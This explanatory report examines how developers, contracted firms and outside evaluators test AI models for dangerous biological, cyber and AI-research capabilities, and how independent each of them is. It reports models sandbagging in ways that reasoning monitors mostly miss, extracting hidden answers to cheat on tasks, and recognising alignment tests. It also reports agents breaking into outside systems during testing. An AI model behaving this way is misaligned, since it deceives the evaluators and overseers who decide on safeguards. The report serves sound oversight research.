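# Independence in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models: developers, contracted firms and outside evaluators

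## What a rule-out evaluation is and what independence adds

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems on its own. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run these tests before releasing a model and sometimes during training. The results help them decide how heavily to guard the model. Outside companies, charities and government bodies also run their own tests, usually with the developer's consent.

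Much dangerous-capability testing consists of rule-out evaluations. A rule-out evaluation is a test, or set of tests, meant to show that a model has not reached a given dangerous capability. If the evaluation doesn't find the capability, the developer can release the model with lighter safeguards, so it has a stake in the result. Often the developer has also designed the tests, run them and written up the results. How much a reader should trust a negative result depends on whether the tests would have found the capability if the model had it, and whether the reader would then have heard about it.

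### Capability thresholds and their tiers

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, defined in advance, at which a developer says it will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic based the first version of its policy, in 2023, on "if-then" commitments of this kind: if a model exceeded a certain level, the company should introduce stricter protection against misuse and theft of the model's weights. Weights are the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model.

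Developers tend to set more than one tier for each kind of harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical. OpenAI describes High capability as capability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as capability that could open unprecedented ones. "Severe harm" here means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

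For biological and chemical threats, a model reaches High if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle through connected equipment without a human. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly distinguishes between non-novel and novel weapons, but its upper tier depends on whether the model can substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

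In cyber security, OpenAI's High tier covers a model that automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. One way for a model to reach the Critical tier is to find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability requires them during development as well. This wording may change, because Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

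Evaluators cannot test most of these thresholds directly, because a direct test of mass harm would be dangerous, so they use proxies. In its biology tests, OpenAI asks models questions about five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, and decides beforehand which scores would indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold. A common proxy in cyber security is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to find a string of text hidden in a target computer system.

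### Why "we did not find it" is the weaker finding

A rule-out evaluation tries to show that a model cannot do something dangerous by showing that it cannot do an easier task. This assumes that anything capable of the dangerous act could also do the easier task, and that the model cannot do the easier task even at its best. The first assumption fails if the easier task is not really a step towards the harm. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives a reason to worry about this: performance varied greatly between areas of cyber security, so a low score in one area was not enough to judge how much a model would help in another. The second assumption fails if the testers never saw the model's best work.

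A positive finding has neither difficulty. If a model has produced a working exploit for a hardened system, we know it can, and it hardly matters who got the result or how many earlier attempts failed.

If a model passes the easier task, the argument for its safety fails, but this does not prove that the model is dangerous. The evaluator can say only that it cannot rule the capability out. Developers may treat that as reason enough to act. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company tightened its controls on a forthcoming model, Astra, for this reason. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported the positive finding some weeks later, after more testing.

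The second premise depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability. The AI Security Institute lists the main methods. Evaluators rewrite prompts, adjust the settings that control how predictable the output is, and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on tasks like those in the test. They build scaffolding, software that lets the model use tools, store files or query itself repeatedly. They also bypass safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it. To do this, the institute asks developers for a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with requests without the public version's refusals.

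Evaluators can easily skimp on elicitation, and outsiders will have trouble noticing. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its own evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. Even careful elicitation soon becomes outdated, because people keep inventing better prompts and scaffolds after the test. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in use.

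If testing misses a dangerous capability that the model has, the result is a false negative. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) contrast this with a false positive, where evaluators overestimate what a model can do, and argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that more access and more time would reduce both. A model could also cause a false negative by underperforming during testing, known as sandbagging. OpenAI's framework addresses this with elicitation that overcomes the sandbagging or, if that fails, with a deliberately high estimate of the model's real ability.

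Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this asymmetry mathematically in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They place dangers on a single scale of severity, and the evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects. Tests for levels above the model's true level cannot detect anything, so the estimate can be below the true level but never above it. If the threshold is y*, the model's true level is y, and the sensitivity of the tests at each level is k, the chance that the whole set of tests fails to detect that a model has crossed the threshold is exp(−∫k), with the integral running from y* to y.

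If k is constant, the chance of a miss shrinks exponentially with how far the model is past the threshold. Tests that catch half of all models at some distance past the threshold would catch three quarters at twice that distance. They are most likely to miss a model that has only just crossed the threshold, which is when a warning would be early enough to be most useful. These sensitivities come from a theoretical model, not from measurements, and Bova and colleagues concede that the distribution will usually be hard to quantify accurately.

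### The four parts of independence

The problems described so far are technical, and even an honest evaluator would face all of them. Independence concerns the evaluator's relationship with the developer. It has four parts, which can vary separately: who selects the evaluator, who pays it, who controls its access to the model, and who controls publication.

A developer that selects its evaluator can pick one it expects to be lenient, or one that is not very good, and so get a reassuring result without anyone lying. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. The developer may also choose whether to have an outside test at all. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI works with third parties on capability tests if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and then "when available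 and feasible".

Payment gives an evaluator a reason to keep the client happy. The prospect of a future salary can have the same effect as a fee, which is presumably why Brundage and colleagues want compulsory disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between the industry and the bodies that check it.

Access affects how well outside evaluators can do their work. Charnock and colleagues report that these evaluators can often only send queries and read outputs, and that they get days rather than weeks. Control over access also gives a developer leverage. Even if it doesn't pay an evaluator, it can pressure the evaluator not to displease it, because it can decline to invite them next time.

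Whoever controls publication decides whether anyone else learns what the evaluator found. A developer may hold a redaction right, which lets it remove information specified in the contract from the report before publication. Some redactions are justified, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen should not be public, but outsiders cannot tell whether a given redaction was justified or merely convenient for the developer. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers mostly grant non-public access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

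### Who does the testing

The developer's own team is usually the best-equipped evaluator, with access to the weights, the helpful-only model, the computing budget and the colleagues who trained the system. It is also the least independent by every measure, and its employer decides what to publish.

Anyone other than the developer who tests the model is a third-party evaluator, whether or not the developer pays them. A contracted firm can bring expertise that the developer lacks, such as in virology. But the developer chooses and pays the firm, and the contract typically sets what the firm may see and say. A nonprofit that the developer doesn't pay relies on grants and donations, so it has no fee to lose over an unwelcome finding. It still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, however, and if its reputation depends on early access, an unwelcome finding could put that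 access at risk.

A government institute spends public money, can choose which risks to examine, and can draw on knowledge of weapons and hostile actors that no private body holds. The AI Security Institute counts the absence of conflicts of interest among the benefits of third-party testing. But by its own account, it relied on the companies for the helpful-only model, the means to fine-tune it, technical discussions with the staff who knew the model best, and enough time before release. A state can also have its own reasons to withhold findings. The institute was still working out how to disclose findings that touched national security, even to the developer concerned. It also thought the science was too young for any independent evaluation to certify a system as safe.

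### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how access and candour trade off against each other. All the numbers in it are invented. Let p be the chance, before any testing, that the model has the capability; s the chance that testing reveals the capability if it is present; and r the chance that the evaluator's finding, once made, reaches the public. Assume that a model without the capability always passes. After a reported negative, the chance that the capability is present all the same is

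p(1 − sr) / [p(1 − sr) + 1 − p].

For example, if p is 0.2, then 200 out of 1,000 models have the capability and 800 do not. A thorough and candid evaluator (s = 0.9, r = 1) finds and reports 180 of the 200. The other 20 are reported as negative along with the 800 harmless models, so the probability that a model with a negative result is dangerous is 20/820, or 2.4%. An equally thorough evaluator with a conflict of interest also finds 180 but reports only 70% of them (r = 0.7), so 74 dangerous models receive a negative result.

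| Evaluator | s | r | Dangerous models among the reported negatives | Chance that the capability is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough and candid | 0.9 | 1 | 20 of 820 | 2.4% |
| Thorough but conflicted | 0.9 | 0.7 | 74 of 874 | 8.5% |
| Candid outsider with poor access | 0.5 | 1 | 100 of 900 | 11.1% |
| Conflicted insider and candid outsider, with independent errors | – | – | 37 of 837 | 4.4% |

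The candid outsider's negative result leaves more doubt than the conflicted insider's, so an independent test without access can be weaker evidence than a test by someone with a stake in the result. On these numbers, the insider's negative is better evidence as long as the insider publishes more than about 56% of what it finds (0.5 divided by 0.9). Below that, the outsider's negative is better. A reader can't tell directly from the published result whether a developer is above that threshold, because s and r enter the formula only as a product. A tester that finds nearly everything but withholds some of it can have the same product as an honest tester of middling skill. The reader can sometimes check the evaluator's access and its freedom to publish, which affect s and r respectively.

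The prior probability, p, matters as much as the choice of evaluator. If p is raised to 0.5, for a model that looks close to the threshold, a rule-out by each of the same three evaluators working alone leaves a 9.1%, 27.0% and 33.3% chance, respectively, that the model is over the threshold. The same tests may therefore be good enough for a weak model but not for its successor. Anthropic acknowledged a similar difficulty in February 2026, when it wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

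The table's last row, where a second evaluator lowers the figure from 8.5% to 4.4%, assumes that the two evaluators' errors are unrelated. If the outsider catches only models that the insider would have caught and reported anyway, the same 74 dangerous models get past both, and the second test adds nothing. Something close to this could happen if both evaluators use the same question sets and scaffolding, or if the developer gives the outsider a version of the model that refuses to answer.

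An outsider with no technique of its own can still help if it is free to publish. Suppose it finds only models that the insider also finds, but publishes every one. It would then expose 30 of the 54 models that the insider found and kept quiet about, and the remaining chance would fall to 5.2%, most of the way to the figure for fully independent errors. A second contractor bound by the same publication terms as the first might well expose none of the 54, even if it were the better tester.

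## How developers test their own models

When a developer concludes from its own tests that a model lacks a dangerous capability, outsiders usually learn of it from a system card, a document published with the model that describes its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's biological tests in enough detail for readers to follow how the company ruled out a capability, from beginning to end, and to see where it had a choice.

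### A biological rule-out, step by step

OpenAI starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm and what stops them. For the High tier (help for novices with known threats), it assumes that a main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially the tacit knowledge people gain by doing experiments and seeing them fail. For the Critical tier, it assumes that the obstacles include thinking up and designing a new pathogen. The tests are based on these assumptions, so if something else stops most novices, such as getting hold of materials, a score on laboratory questions is weak evidence about the danger. OpenAI also uses its biology tests to decide the model's tier for chemical weapons, so it could miss a model that was unusually good at chemistry.

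Developers then choose tests and set a cut-off score for each. The table shows Astra's results. Scores on the High tests count refusals as correct. Where OpenAI reports two results for a Critical test, the table gives the better one.

| Test | Tier | Cut-off | Basis of the cut-off | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 63.1% |
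| Errors in published lab protocols | High | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | High | 80% | Experts' most common answers | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | High | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 63.5% |
| Packaging of a viral shell | Critical | 0.60 | Internal and external expert guidance | 0.53 |
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | Critical | 0.60 | Internal discussion, survey of 14 experts | 0.40 |
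| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | Critical | 0.75 | Internal discussion, survey of 14 experts | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a bacterial virus (lower is better) | Critical | 9.40 | Statistical baseline, internal discussion, survey of 14 experts | 12.58 |

Some of these cut-offs are based on the scores of very few people. The 80th percentile of 12 scientists is roughly the score of the third-best, and a different dozen might have put it several points higher or lower. OpenAI concedes that setting cut-offs for three new Critical tests was difficult, and it expects to change both methods and cut-offs as it learns more. It was also retiring two older Critical tests, but Astra fell far short on those as well, so the change of tests did not alter the outcome in this case.

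Elicitation affected the results. Astra refused many of the 60 questions on tacit knowledge, and its raw score was 63.3%, well under the cut-off. Counting the refusals as successes raised the score to 90%, so Astra exceeded three of the four High cut-offs instead of two. For the Critical tests, OpenAI ran a helpful-only version of the model. It did slightly worse than the ordinary model on the human protein, so refusals probably did not lower Astra's score there.

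Sandbagging is harder to correct for. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately failed, compared with nearly 100% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. The experiment shows what Astra can do when instructed, and gives no sign that it sandbagged on the biology tests. But a low score from Astra is weaker evidence of low capability than the same score from Sol, because monitoring the model's written reasoning now misses most deliberate failures.

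Astra scored above the cut-off on three of the four High tests, so OpenAI treated it as High "precautionarily" and said that laboratory studies might still change this conclusion. Astra did not reach the cut-off on any of the Critical tests, so OpenAI placed it below Critical. OpenAI then published the scores with a summary of its safeguards, but withheld a fuller internal report that it thought could help attackers.

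### Who decides

OpenAI's original framework assigned the technical work to a dedicated Preparedness team. Under the April 2025 version, the results of automated tests go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, both appoints the group's members and chair and makes the final decision on release, and can decide without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

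The group can also decide when to stop testing. If the automated scores stay below their cut-offs, it may conclude that the model is below the tier and recommend no further action. If it wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to get dangerous help from the model) or a laboratory study. It has more reason to ask for one after an unwelcome score, which the extra evidence may then overturn.

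This matters even if everyone is honest. Suppose each stage catches 90% of models over the threshold, the two stages' errors are unrelated, and a negative result in the second stage overrides a positive one in the first. Only 81 of every 100 such models would end up in the higher tier, compared with 90 using the automated tests alone. Keeping the stronger safeguards during the second stage, as OpenAI did for Astra's biology capabilities, only delays the problem if the company later accepts the negative result.

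Anthropic also tests its own models and reports on the tests in two kinds of document. A system card covers one new model, while a risk report covers all of the company's models and presents arguments and evidence about how much catastrophic risk they pose. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the evaluations of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, the company's policy since February 2026 has put less weight on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on overall risk. If a new model is significantly more capable, Anthropic must explain how it affects the last risk report. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of the risk report but had not requested one for the August 2026 edition.

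The two companies differ even on which dangers to assess. OpenAI has capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyber attack and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's August report covers weapons, automated AI research and models that act against their developers' intentions, but does not treat cyber attack as a core threat. Anthropic does test cyber skills, and in September it described Claude Mythos 5.1 and the related Fable 5.1 as its strongest released models at cyber tasks. The same cyber result could therefore put a model in OpenAI's top tier but have no equivalent consequence at Anthropic.

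### Anthropic and novel weapons

Anthropic has two tiers for chemical and biological weapons capabilities, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It also treated Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as a CB-1 model and gave it the same protections as Opus 5.

The decisions were harder for the Mythos models, which are more capable. In June Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It believed that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These two conclusions are consistent only because of how Anthropic defines CB-2.

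Anthropic had recently changed that definition. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks changes to companies' policies, the old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, the model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, but a model could plausibly meet the old definition and not the new one, and Mythos 5 may be one such model.

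MCNAIR found in a published independent assessment that Anthropic's September decision on Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on human judgement, through red-teaming by experts and non-experts. In those exercises, the model failed to show good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice. The newest automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR knew of, an RNA sequence design task, dated from May. Red-teaming comes closer to the real threat than a multiple-choice test, which cannot easily measure strategic judgement. But it is harder to repeat, and readers who see only the conclusion cannot tell whether another panel would have agreed.

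Anthropic can assess models that are not its strongest by comparing them with a stronger one. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 was below its automated-research threshold because the model scored lower than Mythos 5 on every automated test. This saves a lot of work and is reasonable if Mythos 5 was itself below the threshold. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5, the comparison may lead to the same mistake about Sonnet 5.

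### OpenAI and the Critical cyber level

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI still called the evidence preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later.

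The automated tests could not have been conclusive. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model must turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, but some of those flaws may have been in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than Sol on these and also found two previously unreported flaws.

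The strongest evidence came from OpenAI's own security experts, who set Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra broke the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that this build lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. In the kernel, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and had a working attack within 12 hours.

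One route to the Critical tier requires such attacks on "many" hardened systems. One browser and one kernel hardly count as many, though Astra also broke 10 of 22 smaller targets in another internal test, where all but one of the flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI could have argued for more testing before accepting the label. Its cautious reading of the evidence counts in favour of its process, because the label had drawbacks for the company.

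It is less clear whether OpenAI followed the prescribed response exactly. The 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It stopped only the Astra work that did not meet its new security controls. It had separately paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident in July, when other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber test. It also held back its largest training run until 28 August. By the time OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, it believed its safeguards were sufficient, so it announced the designation and the clearance for release together.

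### Applying a tier as a precaution

A developer that cannot rule out that its model has reached a capability tier can apply that tier's safeguards anyway, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, along with expert red-teaming, virology questions and attempts to evade DNA-order screening. Based on these results, Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave enough help to require AI Safety Level 3 protections, so it released the model with them.

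This kind of precaution makes a false negative less important, because the safeguards no longer depend on the test result. It is easiest to take at a lower tier, where the safeguards already exist and users can still have the model. At an upper tier it may mean delaying a release or stopping development, so the developer has much more reason to look for grounds to rule the tier out. OpenAI accepted some of these drawbacks for Astra's cyber skills. Anthropic had real doubt about Mythos 5's capabilities with novel weapons and judged the model to be below the threshold.

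### When models outgrow the tests

A test is saturated when models score so highly on it that it no longer separates one level of ability from the next, so it cannot rule out a dangerous level of ability. OpenAI has retired the two cyber tests it used for the High level because they were saturated, and is considering retiring two of the four High biology tests in the table. A replacement test needs a new cut-off, which has no track record, and the developer often has to choose it while the next model is waiting.

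Automated AI research is a particularly awkward case because developers define the threshold by comparison with their own staff. A model reaches OpenAI's High tier if its effect equals giving each researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Astra solved 32 of 41 debugging problems that had taken OpenAI researchers hours or days. The text of the system card places this result below the cut-off for High but does not state the cut-off, so readers cannot tell how close it was. Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers.

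Developers can make such a judgement by surveying their staff. Employees use the model daily on real work and see failures that benchmarks would miss, but they also know that a "yes" would be bad for their employer. Their answers also depend heavily on exactly what they are asked. An employee may be sure that the model couldn't replace a colleague today but much less sure that it couldn't after three months of work on better tools. A capability threshold arguably concerns the second case. An anonymous survey would be stronger evidence than one with named answers or one in which managers follow up on worrying replies.

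### Changing the rules

A developer can also revise its framework. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks, and said it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. Its conditions for doing so included announcing the change and remaining more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) noted that the company had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, and that experts were divided over the update. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objected that the High cyber threshold was vague and that AI could greatly help human attackers well before it automated their work.

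There is a reasonable case for letting developers revise their thresholds. They write them before they know what the models will be like, and if they could never relax them, they would have an incentive to write lax ones. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts this but wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event. He expects the leading companies to reword or otherwise get around a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed one even if it technically hasn't. If he is right, a developer's good sense is a better guide to its behaviour than its written threshold, but outsiders can check only the threshold.

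### What insiders do better, and how to check them

Internal testing has advantages. OpenAI went from first results to a public warning about Astra within days, which would be hard for an outside body that first had to negotiate access. Some tests use material that a company would not readily share, such as OpenAI's debugging problems, which come from its own research. Internal testing also limits how many people handle a dangerous model or the attacks it has produced.

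A developer's own staff may also push a model harder than outside testers do. Irregular, a security firm that also tested Astra, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, whereas OpenAI's staff saw two. Irregular tested without public internet access, while OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. The targets also differed, so the results are only roughly comparable, but Astra would have looked further from the Critical level on Irregular's results alone.

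Developers who know a system well can still test it carelessly. According to thezvi's account of Anthropic's disclosures, the company's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only in a later review prompted by the events at OpenAI.

A developer can have its testers checked by someone who does not report to the same managers. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose doing this through internal audit, which is standard at listed companies and banks. An internal audit function examines whether an organisation's controls work and reports directly to the board. At an AI developer, it could examine the model (such as whether the dangerous-capability tests are valid), the surrounding systems (such as whether monitoring catches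 misuse) or governance (such as who can override a safety committee).

Gomez and colleagues expect audits of the model to give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but also to cost the most, delay releases the most and go out of date fastest. Audits of governance are cheaper and stay current for longer. When developers rule out dangerous capabilities, a governance auditor who couldn't design a virology test could still establish whether the testers fixed their cut-offs before seeing the scores and completed the elicitation they had planned, and how often the chief executive overruled the advisers.

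The auditors could be employees, an outside firm, or a mixture. Employees pose less of a security risk but may be less independent, so Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists and gives them different levels of access. They also cite Schuett, who doubted how far internal audit could stay independent in a fast-moving company run by its founders. In terms of the earlier worked example, internal audit could raise s, the chance of finding a capability the model has, by exposing poor tests. It would do little to raise r, the chance that the public hears of the finding, unless the board published what the auditors told it.

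## How outside evaluators test models

Third-party evaluators do different jobs, and developers give them different things to work with. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of outside work. In an independent evaluation, outsiders test the model with their own methods. In a methodology review, they check how the developer ran its tests, without repeating them. In expert probing, specialists in a field such as biology try the model on their own problems and rate its help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) groups much the same work by purpose: to confirm the developer's results, to approach the same question by other methods, or to supply expertise the developer lacks.

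These are the developers' own views. The Forum is an industry body describing its members' practices, and OpenAI was writing about tests of its own models. Both are good sources on what developers offer outside evaluators, but are weaker evidence that this is enough.

### What each form involves

The developer gives the evaluator an early version of the model, usually through an API, which lets software send queries and receive answers. Depending on the test, OpenAI may also provide some of its own results, a version with fewer safeguards, or the model's written reasoning, which can reveal sandbagging that the answers alone would not. The evaluator chooses the tests, runs them and returns a judgement about the capability. OpenAI often summarises this judgement in the system card, and the evaluator can publish a fuller report if OpenAI approves it. An outsider's tests are likely to miss different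 things from the developer's. But outsiders' methods vary in quality, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, and few people combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of the field being tested.

In a methodology review, the evaluator mainly studies documents such as test designs, scoring rules and transcripts, and then makes recommendations. OpenAI prefers such reviews when repeating the tests would take computing power and expertise that few outside bodies have. The Forum expects reviews to be most useful early, while the developer can still change its tests. A review can show that a hacking exercise measures puzzle-solving rather than real attack skill, but it cannot catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs the exercise. To catch those, an outsider would have to replicate the test with a nearly identical model and the original prompts and scoring rules, which are often hard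 to get.

OpenAI used expert probing for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. It gave a panel of specialists a helpful-only model, and they worked through their own biological scenarios from beginning to end. They then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves, compared with a novice. An expert can spot a laboratory instruction that sounds right but would not work. However, the panel estimates what a novice would gain without watching one try. Experts may also unknowingly fill gaps in the model's advice, and so overrate its usefulness to someone who couldn't fill them.

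None of these forms gives the evaluator a veto over release. A result affects the decision only if it persuades the developer's decision-makers. OpenAI reports that the experts' scores were part of its overall assessment of both models before release. The Forum suggests that confirming the developer's work may be enough for a model far from a capability threshold, while one close to it may also need testing by other methods. This makes sense because the value of a negative result depends heavily on how likely the model seemed to have the capability before the test, but the developer usually judges how close the model is to the threshold.

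In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks outside evaluators to state the claim they are testing, the scaffolding they used and the budget they allowed. When the AI Security Institute raised the budget for a simulated cyber attack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit.

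The company also wants evaluators to check for refusals, broken tasks, tasks the model has seen before, sandbagging and cheating. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deceptive behaviour by models, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by giving it reason to think that high scores might block its release. The model answered every question correctly in both versions of a question-and-answer test. But in 52% of the samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison samples. It may therefore have answered honestly because it suspected a test, so the result is weaker evidence that it would do the same otherwise.

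### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that mainly studies how well models can carry out long tasks on their own. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR also reviews written safety arguments, and its *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025.

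When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. It also gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the scaffolding of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR set out to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model would complete successfully half the time. METR estimates this by giving a model software tasks of many lengths and fitting a curve to its successes and failures.

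Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffolding. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

| Scoring of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
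|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, is reasonable for measuring what a model achieves within the rules. But it is the least cautious of the three methods for a rule-out evaluation, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids assuming that it couldn't, but removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the ones that would show where Sol starts to fail. The interval therefore extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success pushes the estimate far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

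METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It had encountered the same problem on a smaller scale with GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI, that model's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers removed the successes that came from cheating.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical tier for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it is a weaker check on OpenAI than an independent result would have been, because METR's own measurement had failed and part of the evidence that replaced it came from OpenAI. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, partly because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that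 depended on non-public information.

Sol's misbehaviour also partly reassured METR. The model had cheated and concealed things fairly openly, and OpenAI had noticed and told METR, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* contrasts this with Apollo Research's finding that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. Sol may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them without writing that it does. If it does the latter, monitors that rely on its written reasoning would miss more, and METR would have less reason to be reassured. METR did observe substantial reasoning by Sol about the test environment.

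### Ten days with Claude Opus 5.5

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, outside evaluators including METR and a firm called Frontier Design tested it (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). METR (2026) had API access over 10 business days and used five tasks. One was a restricted version of a popular competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested conceptual reasoning. METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Tasks run through an API reveal more about the first question than the second, which concerns work inside the company.

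Anthropic's own measures did not show that AI had produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. In its system card, Anthropic described the external findings as "consistent with this determination", which is a weaker claim than saying they confirmed it. METR called its evaluation preliminary and had not designed it to check compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

METR later had much deeper access to Anthropic for an 11-week investigation and published the results in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that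 Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because the later one included unreleased models, its central estimate was still just under a doubling, and, according to thezvi, the Opus 5.5 system card had already put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. But anyone who took the September test as outside support for Anthropic's position would have had to reconsider within seven weeks.

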